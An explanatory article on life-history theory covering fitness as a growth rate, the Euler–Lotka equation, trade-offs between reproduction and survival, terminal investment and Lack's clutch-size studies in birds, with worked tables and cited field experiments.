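# Life-history theory and why evolved organisms do not maximize reproductive effort

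## What does natural selection increase, if not the number of offspring?

Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide their time and resources over a lifetime. An organism's life history is its schedule of growth, maturation, reproduction and death. *Notes on Life History Theory* (Munch, 2018) lists the field's main questions, which concern how fast organisms grow, when they mature and breed, how many offspring they have, and why they senesce, or deteriorate with age.

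Most organisms do not turn everything they have into offspring as soon as they can, even though natural selection favours types that leave many descendants. Many trees grow for decades before they set seed, and nearly every animal uses much of its food to stay alive. The explanation also bears on the economic claim that competition among firms or AI agents able to copy themselves must leave only those that reinvest everything they earn.

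Reproductive effort is the share of an organism's resources that it puts into offspring during a given period. Maintenance is the share that goes to the repair, defence and reserves that keep it alive. Species balance the two very differently. A female giant Pacific octopus lives for a few years, lays tens of thousands of eggs in a single brood, stops eating while she guards them, and dies at about the time they hatch. A coast redwood can live for more than two thousand years, shedding seed repeatedly while also growing wood, bark and roots. The octopus's effort at the end of her life is close to the highest possible, far above anything the redwood reaches. Both ways of living have lasted. In any population that holds steady, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed, however many eggs or seeds it produces.

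Natural selection increases fitness, the long-run rate at which a type multiplies relative to its rivals. Fitness is different from the number of offspring produced in one season, and it can also differ from the number produced in a lifetime. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, by Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, opens with the biologist Stephen Stearns's 1976 remark that fitness is "something everyone understands but that no one can define precisely". In the study of life histories, though, a definition based on growth rates is enough for most purposes.

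### Fitness as a rate of growth

In the simplest case, all adults are alike and nothing limits the population. Its size is multiplied each year by a constant growth factor, λ, so after t years a population that began with N₀ members has λᵗN₀. The population holds steady if λ is 1 and grows exponentially if λ is above 1. Ecologists often use the continuous-time rate r, the natural logarithm of λ, which is zero for a steady population.

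Munch compares two clones that start at equal numbers, one with growth factor λ and the other with a smaller factor ω. After t years the faster clone's share of the total is 1/(1 + (ω/λ)ᵗ), which approaches one over time. The slower clone need not decline in number. With factors of 1.05 and 1.02, it grows more than sevenfold in a century while its share falls from a half to about 5 percent. Selection depends on relative growth, so a lineage can keep growing in number while its share of the population falls toward zero.

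These results apply to large numbers, but every new type begins as a single mutant that may die by bad luck. Smith and colleagues cite a classic approximation for its chance of becoming established. If a mutant leaves on average 1 + s surviving offspring, where s is small and the population is otherwise steady, that chance is about 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in offspring number. With a 5 percent advantage and a variance of 1, the chance is about one in ten. A higher growth rate therefore determines which type wins only once that type is common enough for luck to average out, and most advantageous mutants die out before then.

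Real organisms also change with age. A newborn does not breed, and a ten-year-old may breed more or less than a two-year-old. To find the growth factor of such a population, one needs two numbers for each age. In the standard layout, used in the University of Oslo course text *Life tables*, these are the survivorship l, the probability that a newborn lives to that age, and the fecundity m, the number of offspring that a survivor of that age produces. In species with two sexes, biologists usually count only females and their daughters.

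Munch derives the growth factor from these columns in a few lines. This year's newborns have mothers of age one, who were last year's newborns and survived a year, mothers of age two, who were newborns the year before that, and so on. Suppose the number of newborns is itself growing by a factor λ each year. Then last year's crop was smaller than this year's by a factor of λ, and the crop of two years ago by λ². Adding up the contributions of mothers of every age, and dividing through by this year's number of newborns, gives

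1 = l₁m₁/λ + l₂m₂/λ² + l₃m₃/λ³ + …

This is the Euler–Lotka equation. In terms of r, multiplication by e^(−ra) replaces division by λᵃ, and the equation becomes 1 = Σ e^(−ra) lₐmₐ, summed over all ages a. The type's growth rate r is the discount rate at which a newborn's expected offspring, discounted by the age at which it produces them, add up to exactly one. In general no formula gives λ directly, so one has to search for the value that satisfies the equation.

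The discount reflects the share of the population that an offspring makes up when it is born. In a growing population, an offspring produced now makes up a larger share than one produced five years later, when the population is much bigger. In a shrinking population, late offspring count for more than early ones.

The equation rests on strong assumptions, which Taylor and Prum list in *Developmental Axioms in Life History Evolution*: separate age classes, an environment that does not vary (or organisms that do not respond to its variation), no effect of crowding, a stable mix of ages, and exponential growth. Under those conditions, selection should favour the genotype with the highest r.

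### A worked life table

Suppose two types of organism have the same chances of survival. Half of all newborns reach age one, half of those reach age two, half of those reach age three, and none live longer. The early type breeds at ages one and two, while the late type starts at age two and breeds more heavily.

| Age | Share still alive (l) | Early type: offspring per survivor (m) | Early type: l × m | Late type: offspring per survivor (m) | Late type: l × m |
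|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Lifetime total | | | 1.75 | | 2.00 |

A newborn of the late type produces two offspring on average over its life, a seventh more than the 1.75 produced by a newborn of the early type.

The early type has fewer offspring but a higher growth factor. Its Euler–Lotka equation is 1 = 1/λ + 0.75/λ². The solution is exactly λ = 1.5, which makes the two terms two thirds and one third. For the late type the equation is 1 = 1/λ² + 1/λ³, which gives λ ≈ 1.325. The early type therefore grows by 50 percent a year and the late type by about 32 percent. If the two types start in equal numbers with stable age structures, the early type makes up about 78 percent of the combined population after ten years and 92 percent after twenty. It grows faster because its offspring begin breeding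 sooner, as do their offspring in turn.

Smith and colleagues make the same point with continuous rates. If individuals give birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and die at a rate of 0.1, they live for 10 units and produce 0.2/0.1 = 2 offspring on average, and the population grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Doubling both rates doubles the growth rate to 0.2 but leaves average lifetime output at 2, because individuals breed twice as fast and live half as long. Selection will therefore favour the faster-living type while a population recovers from a disaster that killed much of it, even though both types have the same average number of offspring over a lifetime.

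### When lifetime offspring number is the right measure

The lifetime total in the table is written R₀. According to Brommer (2000), in *The evolution of fitness in life-history theory*, r and R₀ are the two most common measures of fitness, and theorists have argued over how far their predictions differ. R₀ is much easier to work with, because setting λ to 1 in the Euler–Lotka equation removes the discounting and leaves a simple sum. As Munch remarks, theorists often assume for this reason that some unspecified mechanism holds the population steady.

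No population grows exponentially for long, so it is often more realistic to assume a steady population. But in a steady population the prevailing type has an R₀ of 1, so it sounds odd to say that selection maximizes R₀. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, resolve this by defining fitness as the growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment that the residents have created. The residents have filled that environment until their own growth rate is zero. A mutant can spread if its growth rate there is above zero, or if its R₀ there is above 1. Once it has replaced the residents, it fills the environment too, and its R₀ falls to 1.

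The outcome then depends on how crowding reduces the residents' survival or reproduction, an effect ecologists call density dependence. Metz and colleagues identify one case in which selection simply maximizes r and another in which it maximizes R₀. The two types in the table can illustrate both.

Suppose crowding removes a third of the survivors of both types each year, at every age. Each type's growth factor then falls by a third. The early type drops from 1.5 to 1 and holds steady, while the late type drops to 0.88 and shrinks by about 12 percent a year. Extra deaths that fall equally on all ages lower every type's r by the same amount, so the type with the highest r without crowding still has the highest r with it. Early breeding keeps its advantage even though the population has stopped growing, because each year of waiting is another year of exposure to the extra deaths.

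Suppose instead that crowding kills only newborns, in their first weeks, and that survivors then live and reproduce as in the table. A population of the late type stops growing when half of its newborns die from crowding, which lowers its R₀ from 2 to 1. An early-type mutant in that population has an R₀ of 0.875 and dies out. In a steady population of the early type, four in seven newborns survive, and a late-type mutant can expect 8/7, or about 1.14, offspring. The late type increases by roughly 5 percent a year until it takes over. Crowding here multiplies every type's lifetime output by the same fraction, so the type with the largest uncrowded R₀ wins.

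Which of the two life histories wins therefore depends on which individuals die from crowding. In a constant environment, R₀ exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds 0, so R₀ measured under the actual crowded conditions correctly predicts whether a mutant will spread. But a ranking based on R₀ measured in good conditions, such as those in a laboratory, may not hold in the field. Mylius and Diekmann (1995) found in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* that the form of density dependence determines which function, if any, a stable life history maximizes.

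To test how much this can matter in practice, Metz and colleagues modeled a single trait, the length of the juvenile period. Individuals that took longer to mature had a higher birth rate as adults. The model let crowding act in six ways, for example through adult deaths, juvenile deaths or the birth rate, and the researchers worked out the best age at maturity in each case. The relation between adult mortality and age at maturity that a field biologist would observe changed radically between versions. They also proved that selection maximizes some fixed quantity only if the trait's effect on fitness, or equivalently the environment's effect, reduces in a precise sense to a single dimension. They suspect that such cases are common in the literature mainly because theorists build their models that way. Saying that selection "maximizes" something is therefore shorthand that needs an account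 of what limits the population.

### Darwinian demons and the division of resources

None of this yet explains why organisms limit their reproductive effort. The early type in the table beat the late type in a growing population, but a type that bred at age one, at the same rate as the early type, and then kept its fecundity up for longer would beat both. Taken to its extreme, this logic leads to what the ecologist Richard Law, in 1979, called a Darwinian demon, an imaginary organism that maximizes every component of fitness at once. Coulson, Felmy and colleagues (2022), in *Density dependent environments can select for extremes of body size*, describe it as a creature that matures immediately after birth, produces infinitely large litters without pause, and never dies. They add that if such creatures existed, we would immediately be overrun by them.

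The demon cannot exist because offspring consist of matter and take energy to build. If a parent takes in 100 units of energy and the smallest viable egg requires 2, it can make at most 50 eggs, and only by leaving nothing for its own upkeep. Maturing at once would not save energy, because an offspring that can breed on its first day needs a working adult body that day, and the parent has to supply most of what growth would otherwise supply. Besides energy, Coulson and colleagues mention water, breeding sites, space free of enemies, and particular molecules that life requires as possible limits. When any of these runs short, improving one component of fitness worsens another, which biologists call a trade-off. Coulson and colleagues note that where no trade-off exists, selection always favours putting resources into early reproduction.

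Some organisms come closer to the demon than others. Uchmański (2006) suggests looking among those that multiply by division or budding, and proposes common duckweed and *Stylaria lacustris*, a small freshwater worm that feeds on algae, as candidates. When a parent splits into two equal halves, each half starts with half the mass of an adult, so it needs little further growth and the generations follow one another quickly. Even so, the parent gives up half its body when it divides.

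The standard picture of a trade-off is the Y-model, which Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong set out in 1986. The stem of the Y represents the resources an organism acquires, and the two arms represent the shares that go to reproduction and survival. If the organism acquires A units and devotes a fraction p to reproduction, called its reproductive effort, then reproduction gets pA and survival gets (1 − p)A. If A is 100, raising p from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the resources for reproduction from 40 to 70 and reduces those for survival from 60 to 30.

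The model separates how much an organism acquires from how it allocates what it has acquired. An animal with an income of 200 and an effort of 0.4 spends 80 on its young and keeps 120 for its own survival. A poorer neighbour with an income of 100 and an effort of 0.6 spends 60 and keeps 40. The richer animal has the larger family despite its lower effort, and it also lives longer, so an observer comparing the two might conclude that reproduction does not reduce survival. But for both animals, each unit spent on young is a unit unavailable for survival. When individuals differ more in income than in how they divide it, breeding and survival will tend to rise together across a population, which makes this trade-off hard to detect by observation alone.

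An organism must also divide its reproductive resources between the number of offspring and the provisions for each. In an example from Macmillan's *Life history traits are shaped by trade-offs*, a tree can make more seeds by making each one smaller. But if small seeds survive less often, the larger crop may leave fewer descendants. Taylor and Prum point out that growth and development can increase the resources an organism is able to acquire later, which eases the trade-off as it ages. The Y-model shows only that resources spent on offspring are unavailable for other uses. The best division depends on how steeply survival and later breeding fall as reproductive effort rises.

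### Restraint and the good of the species

An older explanation of reproductive restraint was that it benefits the group. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food, and that groups with this habit outlast groups without it. The idea is appealing because overpopulation harms everyone in the group.

The group-benefit explanation for restrained breeding is weak when individuals within a group differ in how much they breed. Suppose everyone in a steady population breeds below capacity for the common benefit, except for one in a thousand who inherits a tendency to breed at full capacity without any disadvantage to itself. If the unrestrained type multiplies by 1.05 a year while the others' numbers stay constant, Munch's formula for competing clones shows that it reaches half of the population in about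 142 years. Any later damage from overcrowding affects both types equally, so it does not restore the restrained type. Group benefit could preserve restraint only if whole groups died out and were replaced faster than unrestrained breeders spread within them.

In life-history theory, selection on heritable differences among individuals is enough to explain why organisms reproduce less than they could. If laying fewer eggs this year makes an animal more likely to breed next year, its restraint can raise the growth rate of its own lineage, and the trait spreads for that reason, whether or not the population as a whole benefits. The explanation is more complicated when relatives interact, because an animal that forgoes breeding to help its kin may still be spreading copies of its own genes. Metz and colleagues therefore set aside cases where individuals interact with only a few lasting neighbours,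 some of which biologists analyse with kin-selection models.

In the same paper, Metz and colleagues proved that whenever selection maximizes some quantity, it also drives some measure of the quality of the environment to the lowest level that any available type can withstand. They called this a pessimization principle, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection acts for the good of the species. For example, if a single food supply limits the population, the winning type is the one that can keep its numbers steady on the least food, and it reduces the food to that level once it has taken over.

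## Why can putting more into offspring now lower an organism's fitness?

A parent that dies from the effort of raising this year's young loses every brood it would have raised later. Extra effort therefore raises fitness only when the additional young contribute more to it than the later young the parent can expect to lose. In a 1930 passage that Pianka quotes in *Optimal Reproductive Tactics*, the geneticist R. A. Fisher asked what circumstances would make it profitable for an organism to divert a larger or smaller share of its resources to reproduction.

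### Williams's argument

The biologist George C. Williams set out the reasoning that life-history theory still uses in a book and a journal letter, both published in 1966. An organism's reproductive value is the number of offspring it can expect from its present age onward, with later offspring counting for less if the population is growing. Williams split this total into the offspring expected from the current breeding attempt and the residual reproductive value, the offspring the organism can expect afterwards. More effort now increases the current part but tends to reduce the residual part, because a parent that has used up its reserves is more likely to die before the next season or to breed poorly in it. Biologists call this loss the cost of reproduction.

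Suppose a bird can expect 2 surviving young from her present brood and 6 more in later years. Extra foraging trips would increase the number surviving from the present brood by 15 percent, or 0.3 young. The trips raise her total only if they reduce her expected later young by less than 0.3, which is 5 percent of her residual value. An older bird with the same brood but only 2 later young to expect would gain from the same trips if they reduced her residual value by less than 15 percent.

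The comparison concerns the next unit of effort, so a brood can be worth raising even if the last few trips for it lower the parent's lifetime total. Stearns (2011), in *George Christopher Williams*, a memoir of his colleague, credits the letter's focus on such marginal changes with starting the programme of applying optimality theory to organisms under trade-offs. Williams applied the same reasoning to maintaining the body, which selection favours only to the extent that the body's survival, and perhaps its growth, matters for later reproduction.

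### A model of the best effort

A small model turns the argument into arithmetic. Consider a population of females that all start breeding at age one and are alike from then on. Each year every female breeds with an effort E, which can range from 0 (no breeding) to 1 (everything she has). F(E) is the number of daughters she produces that survive to the next breeding season, and P(E) is her own chance of surviving to it. For each female alive this year, the population next year contains F daughters and, on average, P of the female herself. The growth factor is therefore

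λ = F(E) + P(E).

The Euler–Lotka equation gives the same result. A newborn's expected number of daughters is F at age one, FP at age two, FP² at age three, and so on. The discounted sum of this series is F/(λ − P), and setting it to 1 gives λ = F + P.

Now let a female increase her effort slightly. Her number of daughters rises at the rate F′(E), the slope of the first curve, and her survival falls at the rate −P′(E). As long as the gain is larger than the loss, more effort raises λ. Once the loss is larger, more effort lowers it. If there is a best effort somewhere between nothing and everything, it lies where the two are equal:

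F′(E) = −P′(E).

Suppose a female that puts effort E into breeding has F = √E surviving daughters and a probability P = 0.8(1 − E²) of surviving the year. Her returns diminish, since she must quadruple her effort to double her surviving daughters. Each increase in effort also lowers her chance of survival by more than the last. A female that does not breed has an 80 percent chance of surviving the year. The first tenth of effort lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, and the last tenth lowers it by about 15 points.

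| Effort (E) | Surviving daughters (F) | Parent's survival (P) | Growth factor (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The slope of F is 1/(2√E), and survival falls at the rate 1.6E. Growth is highest where these rates are equal, which gives E^(3/2) = 0.3125, so the best effort is about 0.46 and the growth factor is about 1.31. At an effort of 0.2, a small increase adds daughters more than three times as fast as it reduces survival. At 0.7, the loss in survival is nearly twice the gain in daughters.

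Females that make the full reproductive effort raise 47 percent more young in a season than females at the optimal effort of 0.46, but none of them survives to breed again. Their growth factor is only 1.00, so a group of 100 still numbers 100 after ten years. In the same time, a group of 100 females at the optimum grows to about 1,480, or 94 percent of the combined population. Females at the optimum breed in 2.7 seasons on average and raise 1.8 daughters over a lifetime, while those that make the full effort breed in one season and raise one daughter.

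### Why the shape of the curves matters

Restraint is an advantage in this example because both curves bend. If both were straight lines, with F = E and P = 0.8(1 − E), each additional unit of effort would have the same effect. The growth factor λ would then be 0.8 + 0.2E, which is highest at full effort. If full effort produced only 0.7 surviving daughters, λ would be 0.8 − 0.1E, and any effort would lower it. *Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that straight lines make the best effort either nothing or everything, unless the slopes match exactly and all efforts do equally well. A type that never breeds will die out, but for an organism whose prospects improve with age, a best effort of zero this year can mean waiting until next year.

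With the opposite curvature, moderate effort is the worst choice. Let F be E² and P be 0.8(1 − √E), so that each increase in effort adds more daughters than the last and reduces survival by less. Females that never breed have a growth factor of 0.8, and females that put everything into breeding have a factor of 1, as before. At an effort of 0.34 the factor is only 0.45, because those females lose more than half of their chance of survival and produce only about a tenth of the possible daughters. A parent could face curves like these if it had to make a long and dangerous journey before it could lay any eggs. Such curves favour semelparity, in which an organism reproduces once and then dies.

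An intermediate optimum depends on the curvature of the sum F + P, so diminishing returns in F can produce one even if survival, P, falls in a straight line. For example, if F = √E and P = 0.8(1 − E), the best effort is 0.39. But even when the sum is concave, full effort is still best if the last unit of effort adds more to F than it takes from P.

Madhav Gadgil and William Bossert introduced the comparison of such benefit and cost curves to life-history theory in 1970, using computer calculations for organisms that change with age. Schaffer (1974), in *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*, derived general results for age-structured populations. If the curves for fertility and for survival and growth after breeding all bend downward as effort rises, as those in the table do, the single best schedule of effort involves repeated breeding, and the population evolves toward it from any starting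 point. If the curves bend upward, semelparity usually evolves, though a schedule of repeated breeding sometimes exists alongside it and may not last.

More realistic curves bend one way over part of their range and the other way elsewhere. McKinnon and colleagues discuss feeding chicks as an example. A small increase in food does little for chicks that are close to starving or already receive as much as they can digest, but between these extremes it can greatly improve their chances, so the benefit curve is S-shaped. Guarding the nest may give a straight line instead, because if predators arrive at a constant rate, each additional hour of watching prevents about the same amount of harm.

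Schaffer showed that curves of mixed shape can produce two stable outcomes, often repeated breeding at moderate effort and a single all-out attempt. Levels of effort between the two give lower fitness than either. A population can therefore stay at the outcome with lower fitness, because mutants that put in slightly more or slightly less effort do worse. Two related species in similar environments could then have very different life histories because their ancestors started at different levels of effort. Schaffer suggested that this might explain why some members of the salmon genus *Salmo* survive to breed again, while most members of *Oncorhynchus* do not.

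### Deaths that effort cannot affect

The model also predicts that parents should put more effort into breeding when adults are more likely to die from unrelated causes, such as hard winters or predators, because a parent that will probably die anyway has less to lose. In the example, 80 percent of non-breeding adults survive the year. If we replace 0.8 with a general survival rate s, the best effort is (1/(4s))^(2/3), up to a maximum of 1. The best effort rises from 0.46 to 0.63 if s falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and reaches 1 if s falls to 0.25.

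Stearns recounts Williams's argument that high fecundity results in high mortality in a population limited by its environment. Williams rejected the reverse explanation, that a species evolves high fecundity to replace its dead, and this result does not imply it. The prediction about effort also depends on who dies. If an added danger halves the survival of both adults and young, it halves both the gain and the loss from extra effort, so the best effort stays at 0.46. If it halves only the survival of the young, the best effort falls to 0.29, because each unit of effort now produces fewer surviving daughters.

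In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams compared groups of birds and found that large seabirds and birds of prey, whose adults have very low death rates, seemed to put the least effort into breeding. They often skip nesting seasons, typically have very few young, and may make little attempt to replace lost eggs. Small birds and ground-living birds often lay more and relatively larger eggs, and usually replace any they lose. This pattern fits the prediction, but low mortality may partly be a result of low effort, because adults that put little into breeding will live longer for that reason alone.

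Experiments give this prediction little support so far. If it holds, parents in species with low adult survival should be more willing to work harder when researchers give them extra chicks. McKinnon and colleagues combined 62 studies of 31 bird species and found that adult survival explained little, if any, of the variation between species in how parents responded. But these studies measured how care changed after a manipulation, and two species could respond alike while differing greatly in their usual effort.

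Population growth should also affect effort, because later offspring count for less when a population is expanding. Charnov (2009) modelled organisms whose body size limits how fast they can produce offspring. In that model, the best effort in a growing population is 1 + rL times that in a stable one, where r is the population's growth rate and L is the average adult lifespan. If r is 0.05 per year and adults live ten years on average, the best effort is one and a half times as large.

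### Terminal investment

Williams also predicted that "the intensity of reproductive effort should increase with age". The reasoning applies to any individual whose residual reproductive value is falling. Biologists call the resulting rise in effort terminal investment.

To include it in the model, let V be the reproductive value of a parent that survives to the next season, relative to that of a surviving daughter. The best effort now maximizes F(E) + V·P(E), which requires

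F′(E) = −V·P′(E).

In the worked example, every adult has the same prospects, so V is always 1 and the optimal effort does not change with age. If ageing reduces V to 0.5 while the curves for F and P stay the same, the optimal effort rises from 0.46 to 0.73. Once V drops below about 0.31, the parent does best to put all its resources into reproduction. V depends on how the organism will divide its resources at later ages, so the optimal efforts at different ages have to be worked out together, as Schaffer did for a life history with three stages.

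The assumption that F and P stay the same is a strong one. An old parent may gather less food, or may be more likely to die from the same amount of work. If ageing makes survival fall more steeply as effort rises, this can cancel the effect of a lower V.

Comparisons of old and young animals are also difficult to interpret because weak individuals tend to die early, so the survivors are unusually robust. Creighton, Heflin and Belk (2009) dealt with this problem in burying beetles by comparing females that first bred at different ages. Those that started at 65 days had larger broods than those that started at 28 days, as terminal investment predicts.

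Results from other species are less clear, partly because output is easier to measure than effort. Weladji and colleagues (2002) found that reindeer calves were heaviest when their mothers were seven and lighter after that. But an old mother who eats less can put a larger share of her food into her calf and still give it less. This may be happening in red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, where old mothers had fewer and lighter calves than their body weight would predict, yet suckled them in longer bouts than younger mothers did. Californian oaks look like a true exception. Koenig and colleagues (2017) found that their condition declined late in life, but the trees did not put a growing share of their shrinking resources into reproduction.

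Researchers can also make an animal's prospects appear worse by triggering its immune system with something harmless, such as a dead pathogen. A live infection would confuse the result, since illness itself may reduce breeding. Velando, Drummond and Torres (2006) injected blue-footed boobies, a tropical seabird, with a bacterial molecule before egg-laying. Old birds then raised more young than usual, and young birds raised fewer. The theory predicts this result if the apparent infection left old birds with little prospect of breeding again, while young birds could still expect many more breeding seasons.

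The cricket experiment in *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment in the Pacific field cricket* (2023) separated the effects of age and an immune challenge, and only age had the predicted effect. *Male Mating Preference for Larger Females Does Not Vary Among Age Classes* (2025) reports that old and young males of a long-lived fungus beetle spent equal time courting in the laboratory, although old males in the wild show more courtship effort. The researchers had kept the males alone for several weeks beforehand, and they suggest that this isolation may have led males of all ages to court as if females were scarce.

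Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance in reproductive investment*, combined experiments of this kind on wild animal species. The effects were very mixed, though older animals were more likely than younger ones to increase their investment. These results could still fit the theory. Under a refinement of it, the dynamic threshold model, an animal should protect itself against a mild threat and switch to maximum breeding effort only when the threat makes it unlikely to survive much longer. The same injection might then push a weak or old animal over the threshold but cause a healthy young one to hold back, so individuals would differ more while their average changed little. Foo and colleagues tested for that extra variation and found some support for the model.

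They also describe a theoretical objection. If accumulated damage to the body limits an animal's lifespan, and breeding adds to that damage, most animals facing a threat would leave more offspring by reducing their effort. In the notation above, a threat that lowers V may also make P fall more steeply as effort rises, and the best level of effort depends on the product of the two. Researchers can therefore reliably predict terminal investment only where they have independent evidence that the threat has not also increased the harm from breeding.

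### Have biologists measured the curves?

Stearns objected that biologists had almost never measured the curvature on which these results depend. Pianka describes *Asplanchna*, a microscopic freshwater animal in which higher fecundity goes with lower survival and fewer expected offspring later. But a downward slope like this is compatible with moderate effort, a single all-out attempt or anything between them. To tell these apart, biologists need to know whether the slope gets steeper or shallower as effort rises.

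Detecting curvature takes at least three levels of effort and far more animals than detecting the cost of reproduction. Suppose researchers could assign females in the worked example to efforts of 0.26, 0.46 and 0.66. Survival would be about 75, 63 and 45 percent. The cost of reproduction is the drop of 29 percentage points from the lowest effort to the highest. The curvature appears as a second drop about 6 points larger than the first, and that difference has a larger sampling error. Detecting it as confidently as the cost would take roughly sixty times as many animals in each group. The researchers would also need to measure the young that survive, since the curvature of F matters as much as that of P.

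McKinnon and colleagues write in 2026 that it is "often not known" whether the curves assumed in models of parental care are biologically relevant. But their analysis offers indirect evidence for curves. Parents reduced their care for a smaller brood by more than they increased it for a brood enlarged in the same proportion, as some curved relationships predict. In the worked example, raising the benefit of effort by half raises the best effort by 0.14, while halving the benefit lowers it by 0.17. If the relationships were straight lines, a parent would either not change its effort or switch between no effort and maximum effort.

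But the uneven response has other possible explanations. McKinnon and colleagues point out that changing the number of chicks may also change how parents perceive the risk of predators. An enlarged brood may also need more food than the area can supply, in which case parents could do best by providing less care. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary effort over several levels and follow both the young and their parents until the next breeding season.

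## How many eggs should a bird lay?

Birds suit the study of reproductive effort because researchers can count their eggs and change a pair's workload by moving chicks between nests. In the 1940s, nearly twenty years before Williams wrote on the cost of reproduction, the British ornithologist David Lack began the modern study of clutch size, the number of eggs laid in one nesting attempt. He explained clutch size by selection among individuals, whereas many biologists at the time thought it served the good of the species.

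### The most productive clutch

*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) summarizes Lack's argument that birds that leave fewer young than they could soon decline relative to birds that leave more. Selection therefore favours the clutch size that yields the most surviving young, which Lack thought was the largest number "for which the parents can on the average find enough food". Parents can bring only a limited amount of food to the nest each day, so each additional chick leaves less for the others, and underfed chicks are more likely to die. Beyond a certain clutch size, an additional egg therefore reduces the number of chicks that survive.

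Suppose that each chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − 0.08n. The expected number of survivors is n(1 − 0.08n), which is 3.00 for five eggs, 3.12 for six and 3.08 for seven. A sixth chick has a 52 percent chance of surviving, but it lowers the chances of the other five by 8 percentage points each, or 0.40 chicks in all, so the net gain is 0.12. A seventh chick would have a 44 percent chance of surviving but would lower the expected number of survivors among the other six by 0.48. Biologists call the most productive clutch, here six eggs, the Lack clutch.

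Lack was thinking mainly of species whose parents feed their chicks in the nest, but other limits can also favour smaller clutches. Large broods may make more noise and attract predators, or parents may be unable to keep all the eggs warm. Most shorebirds lay no more than four eggs, although the females can produce more and the chicks leave the nest soon after hatching. In *Reduced chick performance makes supernormal clutches maladaptive in a shorebird*, Heggøy, Wanders and Lislevand (2026) tested whether incubation limits clutch size, using 46 ringed plover nests in northern Norway. They added a fifth egg, made of modelling clay, to about half the nests.

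Incubation averaged 26.3 days in the enlarged clutches and 23.3 days in the others. The share of eggs that failed to hatch did not clearly differ, but chicks from the enlarged clutches hatched lighter and did worse afterwards, enough to make a fifth egg a disadvantage. The added egg was clay, so these parents had no extra chick to raise. The harm therefore came from incubating five eggs, and most of it appeared only after hatching.

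### Adding the parent's survival

Lack's rule counts only the young from one clutch. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991) point out in *Clutch Size* that it gives the right answer for an animal that breeds once or has very few opportunities to breed. For a bird that can nest again next year, the best clutch size also depends on the parent's own survival.

In 1974 the ecologists Eric Charnov and John Krebs added the parent's survival to the calculation. *The Cost of Reproduction in Birds* (Nur 1988) describes their model, in which the best brood size maximizes half the number of young that survive to breed plus the parent's own chance of surviving to the next season. This is again the sum F + P. Each parent gets credit for half of the young, which has the same effect as counting only daughters.

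Suppose that 40 percent of fledglings, the chicks that leave the nest alive, survive to breed. These survivors are called recruits, and dividing them between two parents gives each parent 0.2 recruits per fledgling. Suppose also that a parent raising n chicks survives the year with probability 0.6 − 0.03n.

| Eggs (n) | Chance that each chick fledges | Fledglings | Recruits credited to each parent | Parent's survival | Sum |
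|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 2.72 | 0.544 | 0.48 | 1.024 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.600 | 0.45 | 1.050 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 3.12 | 0.624 | 0.42 | 1.044 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 3.08 | 0.616 | 0.39 | 1.006 |

The sixth egg still adds 0.12 fledglings, worth 0.024 recruits to each parent, but it lowers the parent's survival by 0.03. The best clutch is therefore five eggs, even though six would produce more young.

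The advantage of five over six is slight. If the two types started in equal numbers, the five-egg type would make up only about 64 percent of the total after a century. Selection can act on differences this small, but field biologists can rarely measure them. In Nur's example, based on realistic values for tits, a family of small woodland songbirds, the best brood size falls from 11 to 9 when the parent's survival changes by only a few percentage points. Nur notes that even 1,000 birds in each group would be too few to show a statistically significant difference between 40 and 44 percent survival.

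### What happens when researchers add chicks

The usual test of Lack's idea is to add newly hatched chicks to some nests, remove them from others, and compare the results. Godfray and colleagues found that in most such studies of birds, the natural clutch was equal to the most productive one or a little smaller. In the few studies of invertebrates, it was considerably smaller. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also describe mixed results, with some enlarged broods, and even some reduced ones, producing more surviving young than broods of the natural size. *A genetic tool to manipulate litter size* (Ferrari, Lindholm and König, 2014) cites VanderWerf's 1992 meta-analysis of 42 experiments, in which enlarging the brood did not reduce the number of fledglings.

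The number of fledglings can be a poor guide to the number of recruits. *The individual optimization of fitness* (Pettifor, 2001) reports on 1,392 great tit nests over ten years, including 575 where researchers had changed the size of the brood. Nests with at least two more chicks than the original clutch fledged 11.0 young on average, compared with 8.7 in nests close to their original number. Judged by fledglings alone, the birds were laying too few eggs, but the chicks from enlarged broods were lighter, and those broods did not produce significantly more recruits than the controls in any year.

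Moving chicks after hatching also leaves out part of the work of raising a larger clutch, because the foster parents did not have to produce the extra egg or keep it warm. Ferrari and colleagues cite 1998 work by Monaghan and others showing that producing eggs can substantially affect how well parents raise their young. So even if an enlarged brood yields more recruits, the mother would not necessarily have done better by laying another egg.

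Birds can often lay more eggs than they normally do. *Environmental constraints can explain clutch size differences* notes that a female blue tit, if her circumstances allow, will lay one new egg when researchers remove her first two. Her normal clutch is therefore not simply the most she can produce, though laying a few more eggs might still leave her in worse condition to raise the chicks.

### Why clutches might be smaller than the Lack clutch

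In the Charnov–Krebs model, birds lay small clutches because raising larger broods reduces the parent's chance of survival. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite kestrels, in which larger broods produced more surviving young but shortened the parents' lives. However, *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (2025) suggests that such costs appear only when researchers push a species beyond its natural limits. Pettifor found that parental survival did not depend on brood size, so it cannot explain clutch size in that study.

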